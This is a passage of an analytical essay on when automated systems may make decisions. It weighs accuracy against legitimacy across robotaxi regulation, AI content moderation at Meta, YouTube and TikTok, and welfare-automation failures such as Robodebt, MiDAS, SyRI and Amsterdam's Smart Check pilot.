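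The firefighters' complaint was mostly about how the cars performed. But even robotaxis that drove perfectly would take up road and kerb space, and residents may think that they, or at least their local elected officials, should decide how to use their streets. A state official could reply that roads connect cities and that companies can't design a different car for every council. That is a reasonable argument about which level of government should decide, and crash figures aren't relevant to it.

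Objections about jobs get stronger as the cars improve. At a city council hearing in Boston in July 2025, the Teamsters union and ride-hailing drivers opposed Waymo's plans to operate there, and councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every car. If the cars are already safer than human drivers, such a rule would mainly protect jobs. Its supporters might do better to say so openly, because otherwise a good safety record will seem to refute them. A taxi driver who loses work to a machine has a claim to be heard, and perhaps compensated, by whoever approves the change. This doesn't mean she has necessarily been wronged, any more than if she had lost the work to a new railway line.

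### Who answers for a crash?

When a self-driving car kills someone, it is harder to tell who is responsible than when a human driver does. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber had employed to watch the road from the driver's seat. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Sparrow and Howard had good reason to distrust the use of a human monitor, because people soon stop paying attention when they rarely have to intervene.

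Taking the person out of the car creates a different difficulty, because it can be unclear who is at fault. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo for an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send a notice to the manufacturer instead. Reimer points out that people are still involved, since remote staff can help cars that run into problems. After a crash, the person who made the crucial mistake might be a remote worker, a programmer or the manager who approved the software, or there might be no such person.

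The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle this in advance. It also separates questions that the American debate often runs together.

| Question | How the Act answers it |
|---|---|
| Can the vehicle drive itself safely and legally? | A self-driving test, which applies safety principles set by the government |
| May it drive itself on public roads? | Authorisation by the Secretary of State |
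| Who answers for how it drives? | A company named in the authorisation, plus a licensed operator if nobody on board is in charge |
| May it carry passengers as a taxi service? | A permit, which also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority |

A vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel without anyone controlling or monitoring it, to an acceptable standard of safety and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The government must write its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than average human driving, which includes driving while drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo's 82% figure doesn't show that its cars meet the standard, because the company compares them with all drivers and says there isn't enough data on how far unimpaired people drive.

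Deciding what is acceptable is partly a political choice, and the Act gives it to a minister who answers to Parliament. In America, companies make more of that choice themselves. Waymo says it decides whether new software is "safe enough" through its own safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. It says its crash statistics aren't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

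The Secretary of State "may" authorise a car that passes the British test, but doesn't have to. The company behind the car must also have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to meet its obligations, so an excellent car could be refused because its company is dishonest. The Act makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

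Once the company has taken responsibility, a person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, though she must take over if it gives proper warning. The company can be fined or lose its authorisation. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays victims before anyone establishes fault, and can then try to recover the cost from whoever caused the crash.

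These rules guarantee that someone will answer for a crash, but Susienka asks for more than that in high-stakes decisions. No one at the company will have confronted what a particular turn of the wheel would do to a particular cyclist. That seems a smaller loss in driving than in a courtroom, since human drivers rarely have time to confront it either.

The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027. The Act's permit rules would have let a city in San Francisco's position stop Cruise and Waymo from running a taxi service on its streets, even if their cars had passed every safety test.

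## Content moderation

Facebook never needed a permit to let software take down people's posts, whereas a company needs one to run driverless taxis in California. People also disagree much more about which posts a website should remove than about what counts as a car crash, so a moderation system's error rate depends on whose rules the testers apply.

### What the software decides

*Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) describes two main techniques. One is matching, which finds copies of files that a platform has already banned. The software turns each new picture or video into a hash, a short code that identifies it, and looks for the same or a similar code among the hashes of banned files.

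With matching, the person who put the file in the bank made the judgement, and the software only repeats it, so it can repeat one mistake thousands of times. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, once wrongly banked a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, and its software took the cartoon down wherever people posted it. The Verge reported in 2022 that 215 people had appealed and 98% of the appeals had succeeded. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board, which it had created to review its decisions, took up the case. A match also doesn't show why someone posted a file, and a news site may use the same video as a terrorist group.

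The other technique is classification, which platforms use for posts that nobody has seen before. A program trained on past decisions estimates how likely each post is to break a rule. The company sets two thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the higher one, and a person reviews those that score between the two. The newest systems use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can read both the rule and the post. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, algorithms usually sort the posts and handle some steps themselves, while people get the unclear or sensitive cases.

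Platforms also use scores to rank posts. Ordering posts for human reviewers is not a decision about anyone's speech, although it may determine how long a threat stays up. Ranking a post so low in other users' feeds that almost nobody sees it is a decision about the author's speech, and the author may never find out. Removing a post, disabling an account and rejecting an appeal are plainly such decisions too. If software does all of these, the author may lose her account without any person having looked at her case.

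It also matters when the software acts. Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, contrast preventing speech in advance, which they see as a form of censorship, with censuring it afterwards. Lawyers call a rule that stops speech before publication a prior restraint. Llansó (2020), in *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, objects to such filtering on principle. Even if an upload filter never made a mistake, everyone would still need its approval before speaking. Most people would probably accept a perfect filter for images of child abuse, though, and object to one for political opinions. They may be less worried about needing approval than about what somebody could later add to the list of blocked content.

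### The argument from scale

In 2018 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told American senators that AI tools would be the scalable way to find most harmful content. The volume of posts supports his claim. If people spent 30 seconds on each of a billion posts a day, the work would take over eight million hours, or about a million people on eight-hour shifts. Most posts are harmless, but a person or a machine has to check them to establish that.

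The Oversight Board's co-chairs accept much of this. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues say that Meta's newer AI could find violations on a scale human reviewers can't reach alone and spare those reviewers some of the most horrible material.

Platforms present AI moderation as desirable, even inevitable, because of their size. In the best-known reply, *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie writes that even if platforms could automate moderation effectively, "it is not clear that we should". One can agree that only software could check a billion posts, and that it would do so accurately, without agreeing that anyone may let it decide what people can say.

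Automation is also necessary only if a platform must stay that big, publish everything immediately and check all of it. Gillespie suggests that some platforms may be too big. In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, Heer (2026) likewise blames the problem partly on Meta, which chose to grow to this size and keep adding features that people can abuse.

The platforms are already very large, and someone getting death threats on Instagram can't wait for it to shrink. Moderating by hand also does harm. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur's observation that people disapprove when human moderators are traumatised, then complain about jobs and accountability when AI takes over. Scale is therefore a strong reason to automate some moderation, but it doesn't show which decisions to automate. The case is much stronger for removing known images of child abuse than for judging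 whether a joke about a politician is hateful.

### Choosing which mistakes to make

However a platform moderates, it will make mistakes. An essay in the technology magazine Logic points out that large platforms effectively ask society to tolerate even clearly illegal material, if only briefly. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks platforms should admit that they will make mistakes and choose openly which ones they would rather make.

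The First Amendment is the American constitution's guarantee of free speech, and its tradition is to judge speech one case at a time and by category. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) argues that this approach came under strain online, and that platforms now rely on proportionality and probability. Proportionality means weighing the free speech interest in a post against other interests of society. Probability means accepting that a system handling so many posts will get some wrong, and deciding in advance whether to err towards removing too much or too little.

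Suppose a moderation system screens a million posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. A cautious setting removes 6,000 of those and 1,000 innocent posts. An aggressive setting removes 9,000 of them and 10,000 innocent posts. The cautious setting makes fewer mistakes in total, 5,000 against 11,000, but it leaves up 3,000 more posts that break the rules. If those posts are death threats, the aggressive setting might be better. A company could truthfully advertise that setting as 98.9% accurate, even though most of the posts it removes are innocent.

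Douek mainly addresses the capability question, because she explains what deciding well would mean for a system that can't avoid mistakes. Her demand for openness also bears on permission, but it concerns how a company uses its power. Publishing the setting and its reasons doesn't give the company a right to choose the setting for everyone else.

In March 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers away from work, YouTube announced that software would remove more videos without human review, including some that broke no rules.

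| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

People appealed against just under 3% of removals in both periods, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. This strongly suggests that YouTube was removing more videos that broke no rules, though the number is much harder to estimate. Reinstated videos made up only 1.4% of all removals in the second quarter, but most people never appeal, so the true error rate could have been far higher. The 49% success rate of appeals isn't the error rate either, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal.

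The episode also wasn't a fair contest between software and people. YouTube said it had knowingly accepted lower accuracy so that less harmful material would stay up, and a more cautious setting would have produced different figures. By September it was bringing reviewers back. (The software of 2020 is also a poor guide to what language models can do now.)

YouTube did much of what Douek asks. It announced in advance that it would make more mistakes of a particular kind, explained why and published the results. The people who made the videos still had no say in the decision.

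### Whose rules count as correct?

All these figures depend on a judgment about which removals were mistakes, and in practice the platform makes that judgment by applying its own rules. Those rules can change. In January 2025 Meta dropped restrictions on some speech it had previously treated as harmful, including some criticisms of immigrants, women and transgender people, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. A program that removed one of these posts could therefore have been correct in December 2024 and wrong in February 2025, even if the program itself had not changed.

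The benefits office had a similar problem when the rules on housing costs changed but its software didn't. However, an elected body had made those rules, while Meta, a company, made its own. A user who thinks Meta's old rules protected her from abuse won't be reassured to hear that the software applies the new ones accurately. She objects to the new rules, or to Meta's right to set them, and testing the software against those rules can't address either objection.

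The problem is worse for insults, satire and political claims than for images of child abuse, because reasonable people disagree about them and companies write most of the rules. Legislatures have banned images of child abuse almost everywhere, and hardly anyone disputes their right to do so.

Meta has a serious case for its right to set its own content rules. It built the site, its users accepted its terms, and newspapers have always chosen which letters to print. In 2024 the US Supreme Court said that platforms' choices about what to include in their main feeds can be protected expression. Users can also leave, unlike claimants in Trelleborg, but those who do can lose their friends' contact details or their customers. When the Oversight Board asked for comments on disabled accounts, users described damage to their social lives, mental health and finances.

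If Meta has the right to set the rules, it is hard to see why it may enforce them through contractors but not through software, because neither has any authority of its own. Someone who thinks Meta has too much power over speech should object to both. Aswad and colleagues seem to agree, since they want independent oversight whether people or AI do the moderating.

The choice of software can still change who holds power. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta reportedly used Google's Gemini for moderation before telling staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. During that time, Google may have had some influence over what people could say on Facebook, much as Northpointe gained influence over who stayed in jail.

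### Replacing moderators with language models

In 2025 Meta said that language models were starting to do better than people "for select policy areas", according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, a report from the American public radio station WBHM. The following March, Meta (2026) said it would introduce more advanced AI across its apps once the systems consistently outperformed its existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. It reported that in early tests the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

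Meta's plan in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) closely follows the view that an AI system may make decisions if it makes them well enough. The company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before letting it enforce anything. But Meta keeps some decisions for people, including the final decision on an appeal against losing an account, and doesn't say how well a model would have to perform to take these over. It describes them as complex and high-impact, which could mean either that AI isn't yet good enough to make them or that it shouldn't make them at all.

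By June, language models had taken over half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, and Meta expected them to handle nine in ten for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to heise's summary of a *Financial Times* report. In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. These improvements are smaller than the most impressive results from March.

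Without the original error rate, nobody outside Meta can tell how many posts the 13% represents. If human reviewers made 100 mistakes, the models would make 87, but those 100 mistakes could come from a thousand decisions or a million. An average can also hide large differences between languages. And because Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, good scores may mainly show that the models have learned to judge posts as Meta does, which is what Meta wants but wouldn't reassure someone who thinks Meta judges badly.

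In November 2026 several Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the change had gone badly. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints that the AI often misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes posts it should leave up, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Heer quotes the *Guardian*'s report that some teams have at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta rejected the criticism and repeated its test results.

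Both accounts could be accurate. Meta's tests compare a model's decisions with a reviewer's, but users are also affected by what happens afterwards, including whether anyone answers their complaints. If the model makes 13% fewer mistakes but the company corrects far fewer of them, users may end up worse off. Meta hasn't published the right comparison, which is between the old and new arrangements as a whole. The employees have seen the system from inside, but a few people's impressions can't establish an error rate either.

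TikTok has also replaced moderators with AI, and its figures are even less informative. In October 2024 it said that automated technology removed 80% of the content that broke its rules, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). The figure later rose to over 85%, according to Influencer Marketing Hub's *TikTok AI Shift Puts UK Content Moderation Staff at Risk*. This is the share of removals that software carries out, and TikTok could raise it by dismissing moderators without improving the software.

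In 2025 TikTok planned to close its 150-person Berlin moderation team and give the work to AI and contractors, according to The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025). The team went on strike. As with taxi drivers, the moderators' complaint about losing their jobs would get stronger if the software improved.

In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board agreed that Meta was right to permanently disable an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, because its owner had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. But Meta hadn't reviewed either threat promptly, and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she happened to know. Her case is relevant to the worry that software removes too much, because leaving a post up can also be a serious mistake.

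More than 750 people sent usable comments, mostly about losing their own accounts. Many said Meta's decisions seemed automatic, even on appeal. They volunteered to comment and couldn't see how Meta had decided, so their comments don't show how often its decisions were automatic. But a user who can't tell whether a person considered her appeal has a reasonable complaint even if the result was right. The Board wants platforms to tell users what part automation played and to prioritize human review in borderline cases.

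The Board's own position illustrates Lazar's point that good procedures don't give a decision-maker authority. Under its charter, the Board can't hear ordinary users' appeals against losing their accounts. It considered this case only because Meta referred it.

### Whom users would rather have decide

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people care who moderates. They showed 93 American Facebook users four real posts each, each with a made-up decision to remove it or leave it up. They attributed one decision to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of users. The posts came from a set of nine, on subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, that had divided an earlier group of users especially sharply.

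After each decision, participants rated the process on five questions, such as whether they trusted it and whether Facebook should keep using it. On the combined scale, which had a 20-point range, expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries. Pan and colleagues had expected juries to do best because they are more democratic, but many participants feared that jurors would impose their own opinions.

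People who strongly agreed with a decision gave ratings about 7.4 points higher than people who strongly disagreed, four times the gap between the ratings for experts and algorithms. This held for all four processes. Platforms therefore can't expect a better process to win over most people who think a decision was wrong.

Pan and colleagues chose the outcomes at random, so none of the four processes performed better than another. The experts' advantage must have come from what people already believed about experts, probably including that they get more cases right. About half of participants picked the algorithm as the most impartial process, but 34% picked it as the least trustworthy. Roughly a third of all participants commented on how well algorithms perform, while 2% did so for contractors, so many of the objections to algorithms may be about performance.

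Meta and TikTok mostly choose between contractors and algorithms, and the experiment found no clear difference between them. Contractors scored 0.8 points higher, which could easily be chance in such a small sample. The participants were bystanders, and people who had just lost their own accounts might feel differently. The ratings measure perceived legitimacy, so they can't show who has a right to decide.

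### How European law separates the questions

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, deals with performance and permission in different articles. Article 15 addresses performance by requiring companies that use automated moderation tools to publish indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error, along with any safeguards. It sets no minimum accuracy, so a company can report a very high error rate and still comply.

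Article 20 gives users a right to complain to the platform about decisions such as removing a post, making it less visible or suspending an account. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions on these complaints and bars the platform from making them solely by automated means. There is no exception for very accurate software, so Meta couldn't leave these complaints entirely to a model even if the model never made a mistake.

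The law therefore partly reserves decisions on complaints for people, while allowing software to make the original decision alone. This is a sensible compromise if scale is the problem, since there are far fewer complaints than posts. YouTube received 325,000 appeals in its worst quarter of 2020, few enough for people to read. But the rule protects only people who complain, and it sets no standard for how carefully the supervising staff must consider each case.

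The article's text doesn't show whether lawmakers wanted staff to catch the software's mistakes or thought that users were entitled to a person's attention. If the aim was to catch mistakes, better software might justify repealing the rule.

Error rates under Article 15 also depend on whose rules define an error. The Act lets platforms write many of their own rules, though they must apply them with due regard for users' fundamental rights. Users who lose a complaint can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, but its decisions don't bind the platform. In *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, Chu (2026) compares these bodies with the Oversight Board and finds that the two models differ both in their overall legitimacy and in how they decide. One difference is that the dispute bodies get their role from legislation, while the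 Board gets its from Meta.

The Digital Services Act sets limits and leaves the details to companies, much as Stone and Mittelstadt say parliaments do with insurance. Someone who thinks permission depends on authorisation might conclude that platforms in Europe now have some of the authority they lacked. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a parliament that licenses insurers has decided that they may sell insurance, whereas the Act regulates a power over speech that platforms had already acquired without permission.

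## Welfare decisions

Welfare agencies have produced some of the worst failures of automated decision-making, even though they apply rules written by an elected parliament. Unlike Meta, they don't enforce standards of their own making, and testers can check their decisions against those rules. Courts and inquiries that examined these failures often found that the agency had broken the law as well as made mistakes.

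### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to reclaim money it believed it had overpaid to people on benefits. The scheme used record matching and simple arithmetic, not AI. Its software compared the income people had declared to the benefits agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the agency told the person to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread their earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

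Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefit, earning nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and assigns her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

| | Using her actual income | Using her averaged income |
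|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Supposed debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

With the scheme's 10% penalty, she gets a bill for A$6,435 although she owes nothing. A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight all year and hid it while claiming in the second half would get the same bill, but his debt would be real. The software couldn't distinguish the two cases because it used only the annual total.

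A clerk could have made the same mistake by hand, but staff had previously investigated only about 20,000 such files a year and had asked employers for details before claiming a debt. From September 2016 the agency sent 20,000 letters a week. These figures come from a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), whose overview is the main text of *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

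The Commission also found that the scheme had no lawful basis. The Social Security Act made benefits depend on what people earned each fortnight, and no provision let the agency assume they had earned the average. Government lawyers raised this problem in 2014, before the scheme began. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said that no new legislation was needed, and didn't mention averaging.

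Averaging caused both faults, but either could have occurred without the other. The man who hid his earnings did owe the money, but the agency had no lawful way to establish that from an annual total. If Parliament had passed a law allowing averaging, the woman's debt would have been legal but still unfair, since she would have had to repay money she properly received when she had no income.

A favourable report on accuracy helped to keep the scheme going. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, said he was satisfied that Robodebt followed the legislation and raised accurate debts on the available information. He left out the doubts he had come across about whether averaging was legal. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. (The debts weren't reliably accurate either, because the available information was often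 just the annual total.)

Some people appealed to a tribunal and won, because an average doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The agency recalculated their debts but kept averaging other people's incomes. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone to establish debts, and the Federal Court declared that they were not enough.

By then the scheme had raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against some 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them and cancelled the rest. It settled a class action for A$112 million in 2020, but the Royal Commission later uncovered evidence not considered in that settlement. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000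 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The total cost to the government now exceeds A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says people should receive the money before the end of 2026.

### When the law changes and the software doesn't

Australia has since had a subtler failure. Its job seekers have to do things like apply for work and attend appointments. Under the law until April 2022, the agency "must" reduce or cancel the payments of anyone who persistently failed to do so without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" so that officials could consider whether a penalty was appropriate, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up the same afternoon.

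Nobody updated the software to match the law's new wording. An official still decided whether a job seeker had a reasonable excuse, and if the official recorded that she had none, the computer cancelled her payments. This happened to 964 people before the government paused such cancellations in July 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The department responsible said its policy staff had assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers had assumed the policy staff understood the new wording.

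The software was still doing what the old law required. The legislation also gives the department general permission to use computer programs to make decisions. But the cancellations were unlawful because neither an official nor the program considered whether to cancel. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that Australian courts haven't settled whether a person must make every such discretionary decision.

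Some of the 964 might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances. The department's compensation plan allows for this. According to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the department will compensate people who suffered as a result of an unlawful cancellation, and will consider factors such as whether they still needed the payments. An unlawful decision does not always harm the person it affects, though it often does.

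On 26 October 2026, the employment department (DEWR) restarted some of the penalties it had paused, including cancellations for people who don't re-engage within four weeks. It expects to restart the rest in early 2027. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) and other groups objected that the department hadn't shown that its processes were fair and lawful. They said the department had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in one year before the pause. Evidence that the new process works could answer part of their complaint, but they also doubt that the process protects basic rights.

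### Michigan and the missing hearing

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that could find people guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the case. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread people's earnings evenly over a longer period, so that they seemed to have been working while they claimed benefits. The state's first review rejected 93% of about 22,000 fully automatic findings. A wider review later rejected 85% of 40,195 such findings. Officials had taken some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were also wrong. Altogether the state falsely accused some 40,000 people, a figure also given in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

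Many of these people had no real chance to defend themselves. The agency often sent its questions to online accounts that they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If they didn't answer within ten days, the agency could treat their silence as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, and the state could take it from their wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when the state took their money.

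In 2019 a federal appeals court let claimants pursue their case against agency officials. It held that the claimants had a clearly established right to notice and an opportunity to be heard before the state took their property. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a related case.

A more accurate MiDAS would have accused far fewer innocent people, but it wouldn't have given anyone a hearing. Even someone who has committed fraud is entitled to know the accusation before the state takes her wages. Aziz Huq would point out that courts value hearings largely because they prevent mistakes. But a state that could show its software was almost always right would still have to persuade a court or legislature to relax the requirement before it could skip the hearing.

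### What the Dutch court decided about SyRI

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI had a law that allowed it. SyRI combined records from public bodies on matters such as work, tax, housing and debts, and flagged people for investigation. The government used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Campaign groups, a trade union and two writers challenged SyRI in court.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation breached the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law didn't balance this aim fairly against people's privacy, mainly because the system was too hard to understand and check. The government hadn't disclosed the risk model or the indicators it used, and the law didn't require it to tell people that it had processed their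 data. Someone SyRI had flagged might therefore never find out, and so be unable to dispute the reasons.

The court didn't have to decide whether SyRI flagged the right people. It mentioned the risk of discrimination but didn't find that any had occurred. Nobody outside the government could have properly tested for discrimination without seeing the model. The court also didn't decide whether SyRI fell under Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions.

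Parliament had passed the law behind SyRI in the normal way, but the court still found the law inadequate, which suggests that a vote in parliament is not enough to authorise a system. The court also left room for a more open system, so it did not rule that only human officials may select people to investigate.

### How Amsterdam tried to build a fair system

Amsterdam began designing its own system in 2019. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated it together, and the city gave them several versions of the model. Their account appears in the Pulitzer Center's article, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the technical analysis.

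A caseworker looks at every application for welfare in Amsterdam and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, but they can still delay payments that people badly need. The city wanted its new system, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's job of choosing whom to investigate, but the system couldn't refuse claims.

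The system used a machine-learning model that lets people see how each factor affects the result. It gave every applicant a risk score based on 15 facts, such as their assets, the number of addresses on file and whether they had received benefits before, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that can indicate someone's ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn any prejudices that had influenced those investigations.

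The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

To make the model fair, officials first had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version show how much this choice mattered.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
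|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appeared harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure because it wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall equally on different groups.

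Equalising one measure can make another less equal. The share of applicants wrongly flagged is the share flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong. For Dutch applicants, this is 0.346 × 0.396 = 0.137, or 13.7%. Suppose the model had still flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants but had wrongly flagged only 13.7% of them, the same share as for Dutch applicants. Then about 26% of flags on non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants, so an investigator would have had more reason to trust a flag on a non-Dutch applicant.

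No accuracy test can show which of these inequalities is worse. City officials made that choice. The elected city council only learned about the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. One councillor, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### From promising tests to a failed pilot

The team first tested the model on about a year of earlier applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team also checked the caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people.

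To correct the model, the team changed how much weight each past case had in its training. The team gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This removed most of the bias by nationality, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the change worsened the model's bias against parents, which the city hadn't checked for.

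In a pilot from June to August 2023, Smart Check screened almost 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers did, though the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also changed direction, so it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

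Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low. More than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold, but that wouldn't necessarily have removed the new bias. The pilot was small, so some of the gap between women and men could have been chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 women and 66 of 800 men, the rate for women would have been about 21% higher, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

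The two accounts disagree about how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center's article says a person also reviewed each application, while Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with how caseworkers had performed on earlier applications.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The team had wanted another year to improve it. The project had cost the city roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

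Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although its analysis had found that they were biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to them was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. One possible reason to be stricter with software is that a bad model affects every applicant, whereas caseworkers' individual prejudices may partly cancel out, though the city's figures suggest that they didn't in Amsterdam.

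### Would a successful pilot have been enough?

The Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, officially represented the people whom Smart Check would have screened. It first discussed the plan with city staff in the autumn of 2021. It persuaded them to use fewer variables and leave out age, but not to drop the project. In March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It also called the algorithm disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

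Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Council would ever have supported Smart Check and said there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may have been right that it wouldn't, but an objection that test results can't remove isn't necessarily emotional. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said one of her reasons was that the system might discriminate, which is an objection to how it might perform. The appeal to fundamental rights could also apply to a perfectly accurate model.

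Suppose the pilot had gone as the city hoped. Smart Check might have flagged 80 of the 1,600 applicants, with 25 investigations finding nothing, and spread its mistakes evenly between groups. Caseworkers would have flagged about 7% of the applicants, or 112 people, and perhaps 60 of those investigations would have found nothing. With Smart Check, 35 fewer people would have been investigated needlessly that summer.

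That would have been a strong reason to prefer Smart Check to the caseworkers. It would also have weakened the Council's complaint that the system was disproportionate, since far fewer honest people would have suffered in the effort to catch dishonest ones. The software would still have scored every applicant, but caseworkers already read every application looking for something suspicious.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, questioned whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. This objection doesn't fit Smart Check very well, because the model estimated whether an application already submitted contained an error, which an investigator could then check. De Zwart made a stronger point when he warned that a model could be fair to women and to migrants and still be unfair to migrant women.

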